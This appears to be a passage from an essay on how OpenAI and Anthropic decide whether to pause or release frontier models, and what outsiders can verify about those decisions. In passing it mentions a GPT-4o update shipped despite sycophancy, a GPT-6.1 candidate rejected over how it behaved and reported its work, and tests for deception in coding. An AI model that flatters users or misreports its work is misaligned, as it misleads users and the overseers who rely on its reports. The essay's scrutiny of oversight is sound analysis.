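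OpenAI's monitoring during development has a similar default. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. For the GPT-4o update, the default was to ship, and the model shipped because nobody could show that something was wrong. The default matters most for badly measured traits, since evidence about them is rarely conclusive either way.

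Thresholds cover only the dangers someone has listed. OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6.2 concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, so sycophancy would not have triggered any of them. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach beyond its current framework, which it planned to revise to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. The standard that GPT-6.1 failed seems to belong to this broader approach, since the problem was how the model behaved and reported its work.

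Developers also have to decide what to do when their thresholds require a pause but competitors are close behind. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it withdrew a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

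The argument for such a condition depends on who takes the lead when a developer pauses. Suppose a developer believes its next model carries a 4 per cent risk of disaster if released now and 1 per cent if released after a pause, a competitor's model carries 6 per cent, and the total risk depends on which company is in front. Pausing then cuts the risk to 1 per cent if the developer has a long lead, but raises it to 6 per cent if the competitor is close enough to overtake it.

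Two evenly matched developers can each believe that it is the safer one, and both will then carry on, although each would prefer that both paused. A condition of this kind also removes the minimum standard when competition is closest, which is when a company has the strongest commercial reason to ship. The company is then left with a trade-off between safety and speed, and it has not published the weights.

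Amodei accepts part of this difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that being ahead gives a company more influence over the rest of the industry's safety practices but also speeds up the field. He proposes legislation that would require testing and limit the pace of development for every frontier developer. Such a law would mostly remove the reason for the condition, because a developer that paused would know that the others had to meet the same standard. It would not bind developers in other countries, which is one reason he gives for seeking cooperation with China.

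Anthropic held back releases in the autumn of 2026 while OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2, so it still paused after dropping its promise to do so. But an outsider can predict much less from a company's freedom to pause than from a commitment to pause.

### What outsiders can check

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. AI developers publish nothing like USDA's weights and forecasts, and when they reject a candidate they don't publish its full scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model that shipped, has sections on deception in coding, obeying restrictions, and alignment tests by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. There is no comparable document for GPT-6.1.

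The rejected candidate would be the more informative one. Suppose a candidate is better than the model in service by $\Delta c$ in capability and worse by $\Delta s$ in staying within scope. If the developer uses a weighted sum and rejects the candidate, its weights must satisfy

$$\frac{v_s}{v_c} > \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta s}.$$

If it ships the candidate, the inequality reverses. A record of both kinds of decision, with the scores, would soon narrow down the weights a company uses. It could also show that no fixed weights fit. For example, if a company rejected a gain of 3 points of capability for a loss of 1 point of scope, but accepted a gain of 2 for the same loss, it would be using a minimum standard, changing its weights or relying on something it hadn't measured.

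Amodei made a similar admission about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for letting independent evaluators work inside the companies and wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The recorded cases are probably also a biased sample. A company has to explain a launch that fails in public, and it may benefit from announcing that it held a model back out of caution. It has less reason to mention a launch that went slightly wrong or a candidate that staff dropped without much argument. These cases can therefore show how developers sometimes decide, but not how often a safety test stops a release.

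Tech Trenches questions whether the announced delays are real. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, and Anthropic alone will judge when its security work is good enough for training to begin. But the blog also notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, though the disclosure gives little evidence about whether it was long enough.

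thezvi, a critic of Anthropic's approach, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he thinks risk reports and tests both lack force because nobody has settled who decides whether they are good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept its own separate policy, so a company can satisfy a disclosure rule with a document other than the one that guides its decisions.

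Independent evaluators could check some of this. Anthropic has brought in SecureBio, Accenture and METR, which tests how capable and controllable AI models are, and has promised them access like an employee's. An evaluator with that access could see which candidates failed, what they scored and whether anyone lowered a standard afterwards. thezvi reports that evaluators have so far had less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.
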